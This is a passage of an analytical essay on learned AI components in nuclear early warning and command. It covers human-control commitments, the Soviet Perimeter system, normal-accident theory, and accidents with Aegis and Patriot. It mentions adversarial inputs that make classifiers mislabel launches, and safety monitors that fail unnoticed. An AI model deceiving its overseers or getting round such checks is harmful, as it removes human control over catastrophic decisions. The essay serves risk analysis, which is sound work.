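The draft has struggled to pass, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. On 14 July, a Senate vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 because such motions need 60 votes, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Democrats objected to the war in Iran. The House passed its own version by four votes eight days later, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). In October, the two armed services committees were still receiving appeals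 about the legislation, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). At that point, the weaker 2024 policy was law and the ban on AI launch decisions was still a proposal.

Presidents can change their own rules faster than Congress can change a law. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced one issued under President Biden. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), agencies must still make sure that the systems they field are robust and controllable, and must preserve clear lines of accountability.

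AI companies may have less influence than before over how the military uses their models. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy under which they must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Under such terms, a company could refuse the contract, but it could not sell its model and forbid its use in nuclear decision support. The legal limits therefore matter more, and American law so far deals mainly with the last steps before a launch.

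### What Britain, France and China have promised

In 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in a broader commitment, made in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three governments promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to at least some warning and assessment work. But the paper doesn't specify which actions are critical or how much a person must do to count as involved, so an officer who approves a machine's assessment after ten seconds might satisfy the promise.

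China made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Biden met in Peru and agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a statement, call it "a valuable first step" and say that much work remains. The agreement is political, provides for no inspections, and does not define control. It would allow either country to fully automate its warning systems, as long as a person made the final choice.

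Much less is known about what China is building. Klare wrote in 2020 that China was investing in data fusion and decision support, and cited a study in which Chinese strategists expected AI to transform warfare. This suggests a general interest in military AI, but doesn't show that China has put learned components in its nuclear command.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

Russia inherited the best-known example of automation in nuclear command. Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike might kill them before they could order a response, so they had engineers build a system called Perimeter. Klare describes how it was meant to work:

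1. Perimeter detected a nuclear explosion.
2. It checked for signals from Moscow. If there were none, it treated the silence as a sign that a nuclear strike had hit the capital.
3. It informed launch officers.
4. The officers, who had authority in advance, could then fire without further orders.

In this account, Perimeter left the launching of missiles to officers, though people often call it a doomsday machine. The system automated the judgment that the country's leaders could no longer give orders, and that judgment released the authority to launch. This was an enormous responsibility to give a machine, even with officers carrying out the launch. The system also relied on a detected explosion and a silent communications line, the same two clues that could have misled American officers at Thule.

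None of this required machine learning, since a few written rules could combine the signals. Klare cites Russian media reports that Perimeter still exists and uses some form of AI. Those reports are weak evidence, because "some form of AI" could mean anything from programmed rules to machine learning, and Russia has reasons to want its enemies to believe that retaliation is certain.

Russia also opened a National Defense Control Center in Moscow in 2014. It collects information from many sources and advises senior officers on possible nuclear and conventional responses. Klare sees it as part of a Russian move toward more automation, similar to the American one. Such a center could use machine learning to combine data and support decisions, but its existence doesn't show that it does.

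### What a promise of human control leaves open

A government could keep every promise described so far and still use AI throughout its warning system. One program could select which radar tracks to show the duty team. A second could combine those tracks with intelligence reports and estimate the chance of an attack, and a third could shorten the list of responses and put one at the top. The president would then be free to choose, and officers would carry out the order by hand. The 2022 commitment would also require people to take part in the critical steps before the decision, but they could do so by reviewing the software's output.

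In this example the president controls the choice but not the evidence or the list of options. He has never fully controlled these, since duty officers and planners have always prepared them. But he can ask an officer why she believes a warning, and she can recheck the raw data. There may be nobody who can explain a learned component's output to him in a similar way.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on assessments made by AI, or if AI speeds up events so much that they need it to keep up. Kimball is similarly concerned that staff may have less time to examine the plans behind a decision if software produces them faster. By contrast, software that gave officers more time or showed them conflicting evidence could strengthen human control. The promises don't distinguish between these cases. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026)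 calls for international agreements that would turn the general principle into operational safeguards.

### How much secrecy hides

Budgets show little about AI, even in the United States, which publishes a great deal about its military. In 2019 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that modernizing nuclear command would cost $77 billion over ten years. But according to Klare, neither the 2018 policy review nor the 2020 budget documents listed more automation as a specific aim, partly because many existing parts were already automated. A machine-learning component could therefore be added as one feature of a new radar or computer, without its own budget line.

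The newest spending figures also don't show how much would go to AI in nuclear command. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more in discretionary funds than the administration requested, spread over areas that include munitions, shipbuilding and "strategic force modernization".

Because of secrecy, public statements may understate or overstate AI's role in nuclear command. Governments have good reasons to hide how their warning systems work, so they may have fielded more AI than they admit. But American commanders work for a department that wants every part of the military to adopt AI, and a broad claim that AI is "integral" may make routine data analysis sound more important than it is.

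The evidence on Russia and China is mostly general statements, media reports and outside analysis, some of it several years old. The American military presumably knows more than the public does about Russian and Chinese systems, as their militaries do about American ones, but neither side can be sure how the other's software would respond in a crisis. Outsiders can analyze what a learned component would do at a given point in nuclear command, but they usually can't tell whether a government has installed one there.

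## Whether learned components make nuclear command more complex and more tightly coupled

The political scientist Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the use of AI in nuclear systems is at too early a stage for anyone to say from experience whether it makes nuclear command more prone to accidents. In the meantime, an analyst can make a rougher assessment by asking, for each of Perrow's marks of complexity and coupling, whether a learned component would increase it, would reduce it, or could do either.

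Whether a learned component makes nuclear command more complex and more tightly coupled depends partly on what it replaces. A component added to an existing chain of sensors and officers is one more part that can fail, but one that replaces three older programs may leave the system with fewer parts. A fair comparison is with people and conventionally programmed software doing the same job, since they also make mistakes.

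### The marks of complexity

*Limited understanding.* Engineers nearly always understand a system less well when it has a learned component, because they may find no rule that explains the component's mistakes. In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, the legal scholar Maas (2018) applied Perrow's theory to AI and noted that people may also fail to recognize a near miss. NORAD learned from the chip failure of 1980 because the missile counts on the screens made no sense. A classifier that came close to confirming a false alarm might show the duty team only "rejected", the same word they see every day.

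The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* compares Petrov, who knew how his satellite system could fail, with an official who receives an estimate that a launch is 94 percent probable and cannot reconstruct the reasoning behind it. The difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because NORAD's officers did not fully understand their computers in 1979 either, and nobody could later reproduce the way the exercise data had reached the live display.

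Learned components could worsen or ease the problem of indirect information. Officers already see an attack only as heat and radar echoes, and a classifier that turns those signals into a score adds another step between them and the missile. But software that spots a broken sensor, one of the uses Agahi describes, would help them decide whether to trust the signals.

Williams and Yampolskiy warn in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) that such aids can backfire. At Three Mile Island, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion. Williams and Yampolskiy think software that reports only that something has malfunctioned is easier to fix than software that gives misleading information. They also worry that programs that explain a classifier's output can give plausible but wrong explanations, but they still think such programs are worth adding if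 operators know to question them. Much depends on whether officers can also see the raw data, as SAC's staff could in 1980.

Learned components will usually add feedback loops, because one program's output often becomes another's input. In a hypothetical case, an image classifier labels a fuel truck as a missile launcher. A second program then mentions more launcher activity in its summary of the day's reports, which leads a third to rate a doubtful radar track as more likely to be a missile. If analysts respond by ordering more surveillance of the same area, the classifier gets more chances to repeat its mistake.

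In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, retired general Shanahan (2025) worries about errors that spread in this way. He thinks leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they see, because much of the software would sit in conventional sensors and intelligence systems outside nuclear command. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many other systems feed into them. No simulation can capture how all these systems together would behave in a real crisis.

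Software that keeps learning while in service adds a loop of its own. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a problem called bursting, which engineers met in the 1970s and 1980s with controllers that adjusted their own settings to the machine they ran:

1. During a long calm period, the controller received too little varied data to tell how the machine behaved.
2. Its estimates drifted, with no visible effect.
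3. The machine suddenly began to oscillate.
4. The oscillation supplied varied data, the controller corrected its estimates, and calm returned.

Designers could not predict this because it happened only when the controller was running the real machine. Early warning also has long calm periods, at least in terms of real attacks. A military could avoid the problem by freezing its software between tested updates, but frozen software would not adjust to new kinds of missile.

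*Interacting controls.* Here too, learned components could make the system simpler or more complex. Software that sorted Three Mile Island's hundred alarms into a few likely causes would have given the operators less to keep track of. But engineers tend to surround learned components with safeguards, such as programs that monitor the software's performance or shut it down automatically, and Maas notes that these can fail without anyone noticing or react unexpectedly. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak might well be worth having, but engineers would have to test it together with all the other controls.

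Settings can also interact. Suppose engineers retune a track filter to reject more birds. A second program, trained on the old filter's output, now receives fewer tracks than it ever did in training, so its estimates may change even though nobody has modified it.

Learned components add common-mode connections, a mark of complex systems, when they share a model or training data. Satellites and radars rely on different physics, but if developers train the software for both on the same simulated attacks, both programs may make the same errors. Using different models and different data would reduce this risk.

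### The marks of coupling

Software can't change a missile's flight time, but it can shorten the work that comes before a decision. This could loosen the system's coupling by leaving more time for the decision itself, or tighten it if planners demand the decision sooner.

Learned components could also make the sequence of steps either more or less fixed. A duty officer who finds a warning odd can phone a radar site before doing anything else, but programs that pass results straight to each other have no such pause unless designers build one in. On the other hand, software could examine satellite, radar and intelligence data at once, while a small team might have to take them in turn.

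A filter that removes harmless tracks adds slack by giving officers more time to examine unusual ones. But Horowitz warns that a government that trusted its software completely might employ fewer watch officers or leave them out of the process. A smaller team with good software may do better in routine operation but worse when the software fails.

A new classifier at first gives nuclear command an extra way to do a job, because officers can still do it themselves. As they lose practice, it may end up with fewer substitutes than before. Perrow thought early warning worked fairly well partly because officers dealt with false alarms every day, and a filter that caught most of those alarms would take that practice away. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a wider pattern called practical drift, in which people gradually depart from written procedures to make everyday work easier, leaving the organization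 unprepared when an emergency requires close coordination.

### Three saved minutes

Most of these answers depend on the arrangements people make around the software, and time is the clearest example. Suppose a classifier lets duty teams confirm or reject an alarm three minutes sooner. The table below measures all times from the apparent launch. Its figures are invented, except that radar can detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch.

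| | No classifier | Classifier, old deadline | Classifier, earlier deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty teams report | Minute 8 | Minute 5 | Minute 5 |
| Leaders must decide by | Minute 12 | Minute 12 | Minute 9 |
| Time for leaders | 4 minutes | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Radar evidence, at minute 10 | 2 minutes before the deadline | 2 minutes before the deadline | 1 minute too late |
| Time for leaders if the classifier breaks down | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 minute |

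If the deadline stays the same, leaders have seven minutes to decide instead of four. If planners bring it forward by three minutes, leaders are back to four minutes and must also decide before the radar evidence arrives. The system is then more dangerous than it was without the classifier, even though the classifier works as its designers intended. It is also more fragile, because leaders would have only one minute if the classifier broke down.

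The model of false alarms by Barrett and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much the extra minutes would help. If its 3.5-minute average for resolving an alarm applied after the duty teams had reported, about 32 percent of false alarms would still be unresolved after four minutes and 14 percent after seven. The classifier would cut the unresolved share by more than half, but the earlier deadline would raise it back to about 32 percent.

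Planners would have reasons to move the deadline earlier. If an attack is real, launching sooner leaves more time to get missiles out of their silos, and an enemy might deploy faster missiles. The deadline could also move without a formal decision. Once duty teams routinely report at minute five, aides may come to expect the president's answer by minute nine.

Nuclear-armed states are tempted to build systems that shorten the time between detection and decision. The Irregular Warfare Center says all nine are building and deploying such systems, but public evidence doesn't support so broad a claim.

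### The case that AI makes accidents more likely

Maas thinks many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. He argues that the software is opaque, which makes errors hard to notice, and fast, which makes them hard to stop even once noticed. Its developers and operators also have goals other than safety, and competition pushes them to deploy systems with relatively little testing. Keeping a person in the process may not help if that person has no time to intervene, or has learned to accept the software's proposals without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias.

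Maas expects less danger where human organizations are slow to act on the software's output, or where everyone involved has an interest in safety. He thinks neither condition holds on a battlefield.

In nuclear command, people decide whether to launch after a warning, but launch on warning leaves them only minutes. Rival governments want to avoid an accidental war, but each also wants its own missiles to survive an attack, which creates the time pressure. Maas's argument is therefore strongest for software used during those minutes and much weaker for software that helps planners in peacetime.

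Learned components are also open to deliberate deception. Williams and Yampolskiy note that changing a single pixel can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. An enemy might similarly make a real launch look harmless, or a third party might make a harmless object look like a missile. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, wrote that there was no known solution to such attacks, and that machine learning was not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control. AI has improved greatly since then, so the judgment about maturity needs to be tested again, but high accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't protect a system from inputs designed to fool it.

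The same three authors also worry about AI in conventional forces. Militaries want it partly to fight at "machine speed", faster than an opponent can respond. In his later article, Horowitz explains how this speed could affect nuclear command. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war within hours, or being killed before they can give an order, may adopt launch on warning or authorize subordinates in advance to fire. AI could then make nuclear command more tightly coupled even if the command system contained no learned components.

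Horowitz also presents the opposing view, and thinks both may be correct at different stages in the life of a technology. On this more optimistic view, militaries want systems that work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control over their most destructive weapons. Nuclear powers also plan for conventional wars that go badly. These are good reasons to doubt that a government would hand early warning entirely to software. They are less reassuring about accidents, because NORAD also wanted reliable computers, and its computers still produced a false alarm in 1979.

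Horowitz expects the temptation to take risks with AI to be greatest in countries that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. If he is right, the governments most likely to take these risks are also among those whose systems outsiders know least about.

### The case that AI makes accidents less likely

AI might reduce the pressure to launch quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) argue that it could improve early warning and make a country's retaliatory forces more resilient, if governments use it properly. Resilience matters more for coupling, because a president who is confident that enough weapons and communications will survive can wait, and waiting helps against every kind of false alarm, including unforeseen ones.

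These benefits are still mostly predictions because, as Scharre and Depp wrote in their June 2026 reassessment, the Pentagon has given nuclear uses of AI lower priority.

Horowitz suggests that faster detection could also have a psychological advantage, by giving decision-makers time for deliberate thinking instead of snap judgments. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, doubts that speed is where AI can help most, because satellites and radars already detect and track missiles quickly. He instead proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that no attack was under way and present it to leaders who might otherwise, in a phrase he quotes from the physicist Richard Garwin, "simply … endorse the claim of the sensors".

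This idea is attractive because software would fill the role Petrov had in 1983. Leaders who ignored the software when it was wrong would be no worse off than before. If they believed it during a real attack, they could lose the missiles in the silos but would still have submarines at sea.

Sankaran suggests training the algorithm on past false alarms. It could learn a great deal about ordinary false alarms from NORAD's thousands of routine conferences. But the serious computer alarms of 1979 and 1980 had different causes, and an algorithm trained on both might still miss an alarm with a third cause. A list of general questions might be more useful than a classifier for catching such an alarm: is the attack far too small, do the numbers make sense, and do the other sensors show the same attack?

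One of Sankaran's own examples shows that better information doesn't always make a crisis safer. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed a nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer, and parts of the Soviet forces went on unusual alert. Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force general, recommended leaving US forces as they were. A later official review called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision", because he had not known how tense the situation was. If software had detected the Soviet alert and explained its importance, Perroots might have stayed calm for better reasons, or he might have raised the American alert level and frightened Moscow further.

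Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, wants AI to predict such reactions. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) imagines American forces considering a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base. A model might give a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in response, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several, and the software would never choose targets or order a strike.

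Peters argues that if models can predict an enemy's behavior better than people can, "it's irresponsible not to use them". That is hard to test because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so nobody can check whether a 2 percent estimate should have been 20 percent. Human planners have no better data, but their disagreements reveal uncertainty that a single set of percentages may hide. The proposal is safest when planners have days to compare the model's estimates with other views. It would tighten coupling more if a commander asked for the same figures minutes before a strike.

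### A second reading of the same data

Supporters expect better checking to be one of AI's main benefits, but a check is worth much less if it relies on the same evidence as the original warning. If a satellite's software reports a launch and a classifier then examines the satellite's data and agrees, officers might count two sources even though both reports come from the same data.

Some invented numbers show the size of the error. Suppose that out of 1,001 serious satellite alarms, one is real and 1,000 are false.

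- An *independent check*, such as radar, confirms the real attack and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the false alarms, or 10 of them. A confirmed alarm is then real one time in 11, or about 9 percent of the time.
- A *classifier that rereads the satellite data* also confirms the real attack. But whatever fooled the satellite's software, such as sunlight on high clouds, fools the classifier 90 percent of the time, so it wrongly confirms 900 false alarms. A confirmed alarm is real one time in 901, or about 0.1 percent of the time.

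Officers who mistook the classifier for an independent check would overestimate the chance of an attack by a factor of about 80. If a future rule required warnings from two sources, as NORAD's did during the Cold War, and counted the classifier as one of them, the same patch of sunlight could trigger both warnings.

The classifier in this example would still be somewhat useful. It never rejects the real attack, so the 100 alarms it rejects are certainly false. Officers should take its rejections seriously and give its confirmations almost no weight. That rule is hard to follow under pressure, especially if the screen shows both results the same way.

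### Software and people as one organization

Dietterich (2018), a computer scientist, argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that AI should be used where mistakes could be catastrophic only if the people and the software together work as a high-reliability organization, the kind that the Berkeley researchers studied on aircraft carriers. If the surrounding organization can't achieve that, he would not deploy the software.

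Dietterich illustrates the condition with police face recognition. At 15 public events, software used by police in South Wales correctly identified 234 people with outstanding warrants and produced 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of its alarms were wrong. He thinks a police force could still use such software reliably if people checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the mistakes. But he can't imagine how an officer wearing a camera, face to face with a suspect who may be armed, could handle a false match safely.

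Nuclear command contains both situations. A duty team sorting radar tracks on an ordinary day can check the software's output, record its errors and ask for changes. A president with four minutes to decide is closer to the officer with the camera. The same classifier could therefore meet Dietterich's condition when the duty team uses it but not when the president relies on it. The proportion of false alarms is also higher than in South Wales, since every warning of a large nuclear attack so far has been false.

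Dietterich wants the software to meet standards as well. It should combine several different models, watch for anomalies and near misses, and behave in ways that the people working with it can predict. He also wants it to monitor those people for overconfidence or lapses of attention, and to be able to halt operations when it finds them. The power to halt operations suits nuclear command badly, because a government that plans to launch on warning is unlikely to let software stop it during a real attack.

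Even a well-run organization needs time to learn how far to trust its software. Horowitz expects people to trust a new system too much at first, then too little, perhaps after an accident, and to judge it about right only with experience. Too little trust can also do harm, because officers may ignore a correct finding that an alarm is false. Still, he thinks slightly too much doubt about a good missile-warning program could help protect against automation bias. Experience is hard to get in nuclear command, where exercises have to substitute for real attacks. Leveson would reject the software before this stage, because she thinks engineers can't assure its behavior.

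### From maintenance to automatic launch

Dietterich's condition gets harder to meet as software moves closer to the decision. Shanahan sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design and for weapon safety and security. Using AI to advise leaders after a warning is much riskier. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* raises the possibility that people with too much information and too little time will in effect let the computer judge for them. Horowitz and colleagues add that automated systems could narrow the options leaders consider.

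Automatic launch is unusual because it might make a country's own system simpler. Removing people removes parts and connections, just as leaving out the astronaut would have simplified Project Mercury's capsule. But nobody could then stop a launch based on a mistake. Horowitz and colleagues think a government might still automate its launch procedures, or threaten to, to gain an advantage over its rivals. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, consider how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Such a threat works best if the other side believes nobody can interrupt the launch, so its value would come from the tight coupling.

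The table places each function on Perrow's two axes. Each entry compares a system with the learned component to the same system without it, and assumes that the government keeps launch on warning as an option. The entries are judgments based on Perrow's marks, not measurements.

| Function of the learned component | Complexity | Coupling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling maintenance | Little change | Little change | Crews can inspect the equipment before they act on the advice |
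| Modeling warheads and their safety | Slightly higher | Little change | Scientists have months to compare the model with other evidence |
| Detecting faulty sensors | Lower, if officers still see the raw data | Looser | Officers learn sooner which readings to doubt |
| Guarding networks against intruders | Higher | Tighter, if the software can cut connections by itself | A mistaken block could look like the loss of a sensor in an attack |
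| Preparing strike options in peacetime | Higher | Little change | The software may hide assumptions, but planners have time to find them |
| Predicting an enemy's reactions | Higher | Little change in peacetime, tighter in a crisis | Nobody can check the estimates against a real nuclear war |
| Rejecting false missile tracks | Could go either way | Looser if the deadline stays, tighter if it moves | Officers see fewer false tracks but understand the filter less well |
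| Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data | Higher | Could go either way | The software saves time but connects sources that used to check each other |
| Recommending a response after a warning | Higher | Tighter | Leaders have only minutes to question the advice |
| Routing launch orders through damaged networks | Slightly higher | Looser if leaders use the reliability to wait | Leaders who trust the network have less reason to hurry |
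| Launching automatically | Possibly lower within one country, higher between rivals | Much tighter | Nobody can stop a launch that begins with a mistake |

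## Accidents with automated military systems already in service

Since at least the 1980s, militaries have used software in decisions that take only minutes, and investigators have examined some of the resulting accidents in detail. *Machine Failing* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares three American accidents with one success. Ding thinks normal accident theory and high reliability theory both focus too late in a system's life, on how a military runs it, when many of the important mistakes are already in the software.

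### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracked aircraft by radar and automated much of the work of aiming at them. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the events from the ship's data tapes, in Greenwich time:

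1. *06:47.* The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared, and Aegis detected it 47 nautical miles away. The Vincennes was already in a gun battle with Iranian small boats.
2. *06:50.* An operator's identification device showed a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and he reported a possible F-14. He had aimed the device at the airfield, and it did not follow the airliner as it flew away. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.
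3. *06:51.* An officer jumped up and said the plane might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge this.
4. *06:53.* The airliner climbed past 11,000 feet. An operator began calling out that it was descending. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of him, which showed the plane climbing.
5. *06:54.* Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

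Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His large screen showed each aircraft's position, course and speed but not its altitude, so he relied on what people told him. He also had reasons to fear an attack. Iraq had hit another American warship by mistake the year before, and intelligence reports had warned of Iranian action that weekend.

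The investigators concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that stress had led the crew to fit the evidence to the attack they expected. They also thought the operator might have read out the plane's shrinking distance as its altitude. Ding discusses another possibility from a later study by Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer. Aegis first labeled the airliner 4474, then automatically changed the label to 4131. The old number went to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away, so anyone who asked about 4474 would have heard about a descending plane.

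The official report rules out a mix-up because no two aircraft shared the number 4131, but someone could still have looked up the airliner's old number, 4474. The report's own timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as about 450 knots, but it was about 380. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that they had the other aircraft's speed. If Dotterway is right, the shootdown looks much more like one of Perrow's system accidents than it would if a tired operator had misread a number.

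### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was used mainly to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired. The target was a British Tornado returning to base, and both men aboard died.

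The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes, found several contributing causes, including these:

- The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display.
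- The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the plane's path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

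The Army then ordered Patriot batteries out of automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched it back on, according to Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*. About ten days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Ding links this accident to "ghost tracks", false missile paths that could appear when Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a television reporter who had been with a Patriot battery describes how operators wondered whether the missiles on their screens were real. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and its pilot fired at the battery, killing no one.

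The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none of the nine did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in the same period, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 missions. That rate would look excellent in a test. Yet by these figures, two of the eleven targets that Patriots fired at were friendly, because real missiles were so rare.

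### What the person in the loop could check

Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, told Breaking Defense that designers can't rely as much as they would like on people to catch a machine's mistakes. Militaries often promise to keep a "human in the loop", a person with the final say on using a weapon. But that person is not an independent check on the machine if it supplies all the information for the decision.

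The Tornado case fits Danzig's warning. The Patriot crew could approve or reject the software's classification, but they had almost nothing else to judge it by. On the Vincennes, the data were correct but the crew misread them, so checking a console would have helped. Keeping people in the loop works only if they have good information and time to use it.

Approval from a superior added little protection. Before firing, Rogers asked the admiral who commanded American forces in the Gulf to concur. The admiral agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The admiral had no usable live data from the ship, so he could not verify what Rogers told him, and both officers relied on the same report. A president who approves a response to a warning could be in the same position unless someone has checked the warning against another sensor.

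### Accidents set up years earlier

Ding's explanation begins with how the Pentagon buys software. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, officials and contractors set the requirements first, then design, build and test the system. Operators usually don't get to try it until near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding argues that this makes accidents more likely in three ways: screens and controls are confusing, developers don't learn how people will really use the system, and known flaws stay in place because fixing them would cost too much.

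In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, who had served on warships in Vietnam, was an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis. He argued for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers refused, partly for sensible reasons, such as limited screen space and the risk of overloading operators with information. After the shootdown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended looking into such a display.

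Testers had found earlier that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor included it in training. The main identification system had also performed badly in exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a fix. In 1991, a Patriot failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia, because the Patriot's clock lost precision when its computer ran for a long time. Engineers already had a software patch, but had given it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system that long without restarting it.

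In the third accident Ding describes, on 21 August 2017, the destroyer John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the captain had put the ship's touch-screen steering system into backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards and let crew at different stations take control. The crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The captain often used this mode, partly because he didn't understand some of the automatic functions. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on designing equipment for people, and crews it surveyed after the accident overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

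The successful case in Ding's study is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The Air Force planned the flights with software from its own development team, Kessel Run, which worked closely with users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team fixed it within 12 hours.

Ding makes a good case that the causes of these accidents arose long before the day they happened. The comparison with Kabul is weaker evidence that a different way of buying software would have prevented them. Planning flights is unlike deciding whether to fire in the next minute, and one successful mission is little evidence of long-term safety. Ding also doesn't count how many systems built by the waterfall method never had a serious accident.

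Ding doubts that constant updates without fixed requirements would suit nuclear command, so a compromise with Leveson's insistence on careful specification is possible. Duty officers could try out mock-ups of a warning display before engineers settled the requirements and checked the finished software against them.

### Does this weaken Perrow's theory?

Ding's evidence fits poorly with Perrow's theory because somebody had anticipated many of these flaws. The table compares what people knew beforehand with what the operators could see.

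| Flaw | Who knew beforehand | What operators could see |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis did not show whether a plane was climbing | An engineer at the manufacturer | Separate altitude readings, which they had to compare themselves |
| Patriot could mistake a plane for an anti-radiation missile | Army testers | A missile symbol |
| Patriot's identification system was unreliable | Crews, pilots and people who ran exercises | No reply, as with an enemy missile |
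| Several Patriot radars could create ghost tracks | Apparently nobody, before the war | Missile tracks that might or might not be real |
| The McCain's steering controls were confusing | Crews, who often disabled the touch screen | A crowded display that was hard to interpret |

The accidents weaken Perrow's claim that they were inevitable. Better criteria in the Patriot's software or a working identification signal would probably have saved the Tornado. As Ding rightly argues, this suggests giving operators more influence over the design, a remedy the theory tends to neglect.

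People had warned of flaws, but nobody seems to have predicted the accident those flaws would contribute to, in which a Tornado with an undetected electrical fault descended toward a battery that lacked both its codes and its communications equipment. Like the engineers' memo before Three Mile Island, the warnings did not help the people at the controls. This supports Perrow's account of what operators experience. Ding also accepts that bad software development can make a system complex and tightly coupled.

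High reliability theorists can also find some support in these accidents. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby American warship, judged the Iranian airliner not to be a threat, and members of his crew thought it was a commercial flight. But the Sides was not in a gun battle, and the plane was not flying toward it. Ding doubts that better training alone would have prevented the accidents, because the Patriot crews had so little time and information.

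### How far the comparison goes

Almost all of the software in these accidents followed rules that people had written, so investigators could find the overly broad definition in the Patriot's computer and recommend a narrower one. To correct a mistake in a learned component, engineers would have to retrain it, which could change its behavior in other cases.

Air defense crews also get far more practice with real conditions than nuclear command crews do. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war. Governments almost never exercise the whole nuclear command system under real conditions, so a flaw that appears only during an attack could stay hidden for decades.

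Nuclear command is safer in other ways. A single Patriot crew could fire on its own authority after a minute, while American nuclear command has several command posts, different kinds of sensors and usually more time. But Rogers would have risked his ship by holding fire, and nuclear commanders face similar pressure not to wait.

### Accidents involving learned components

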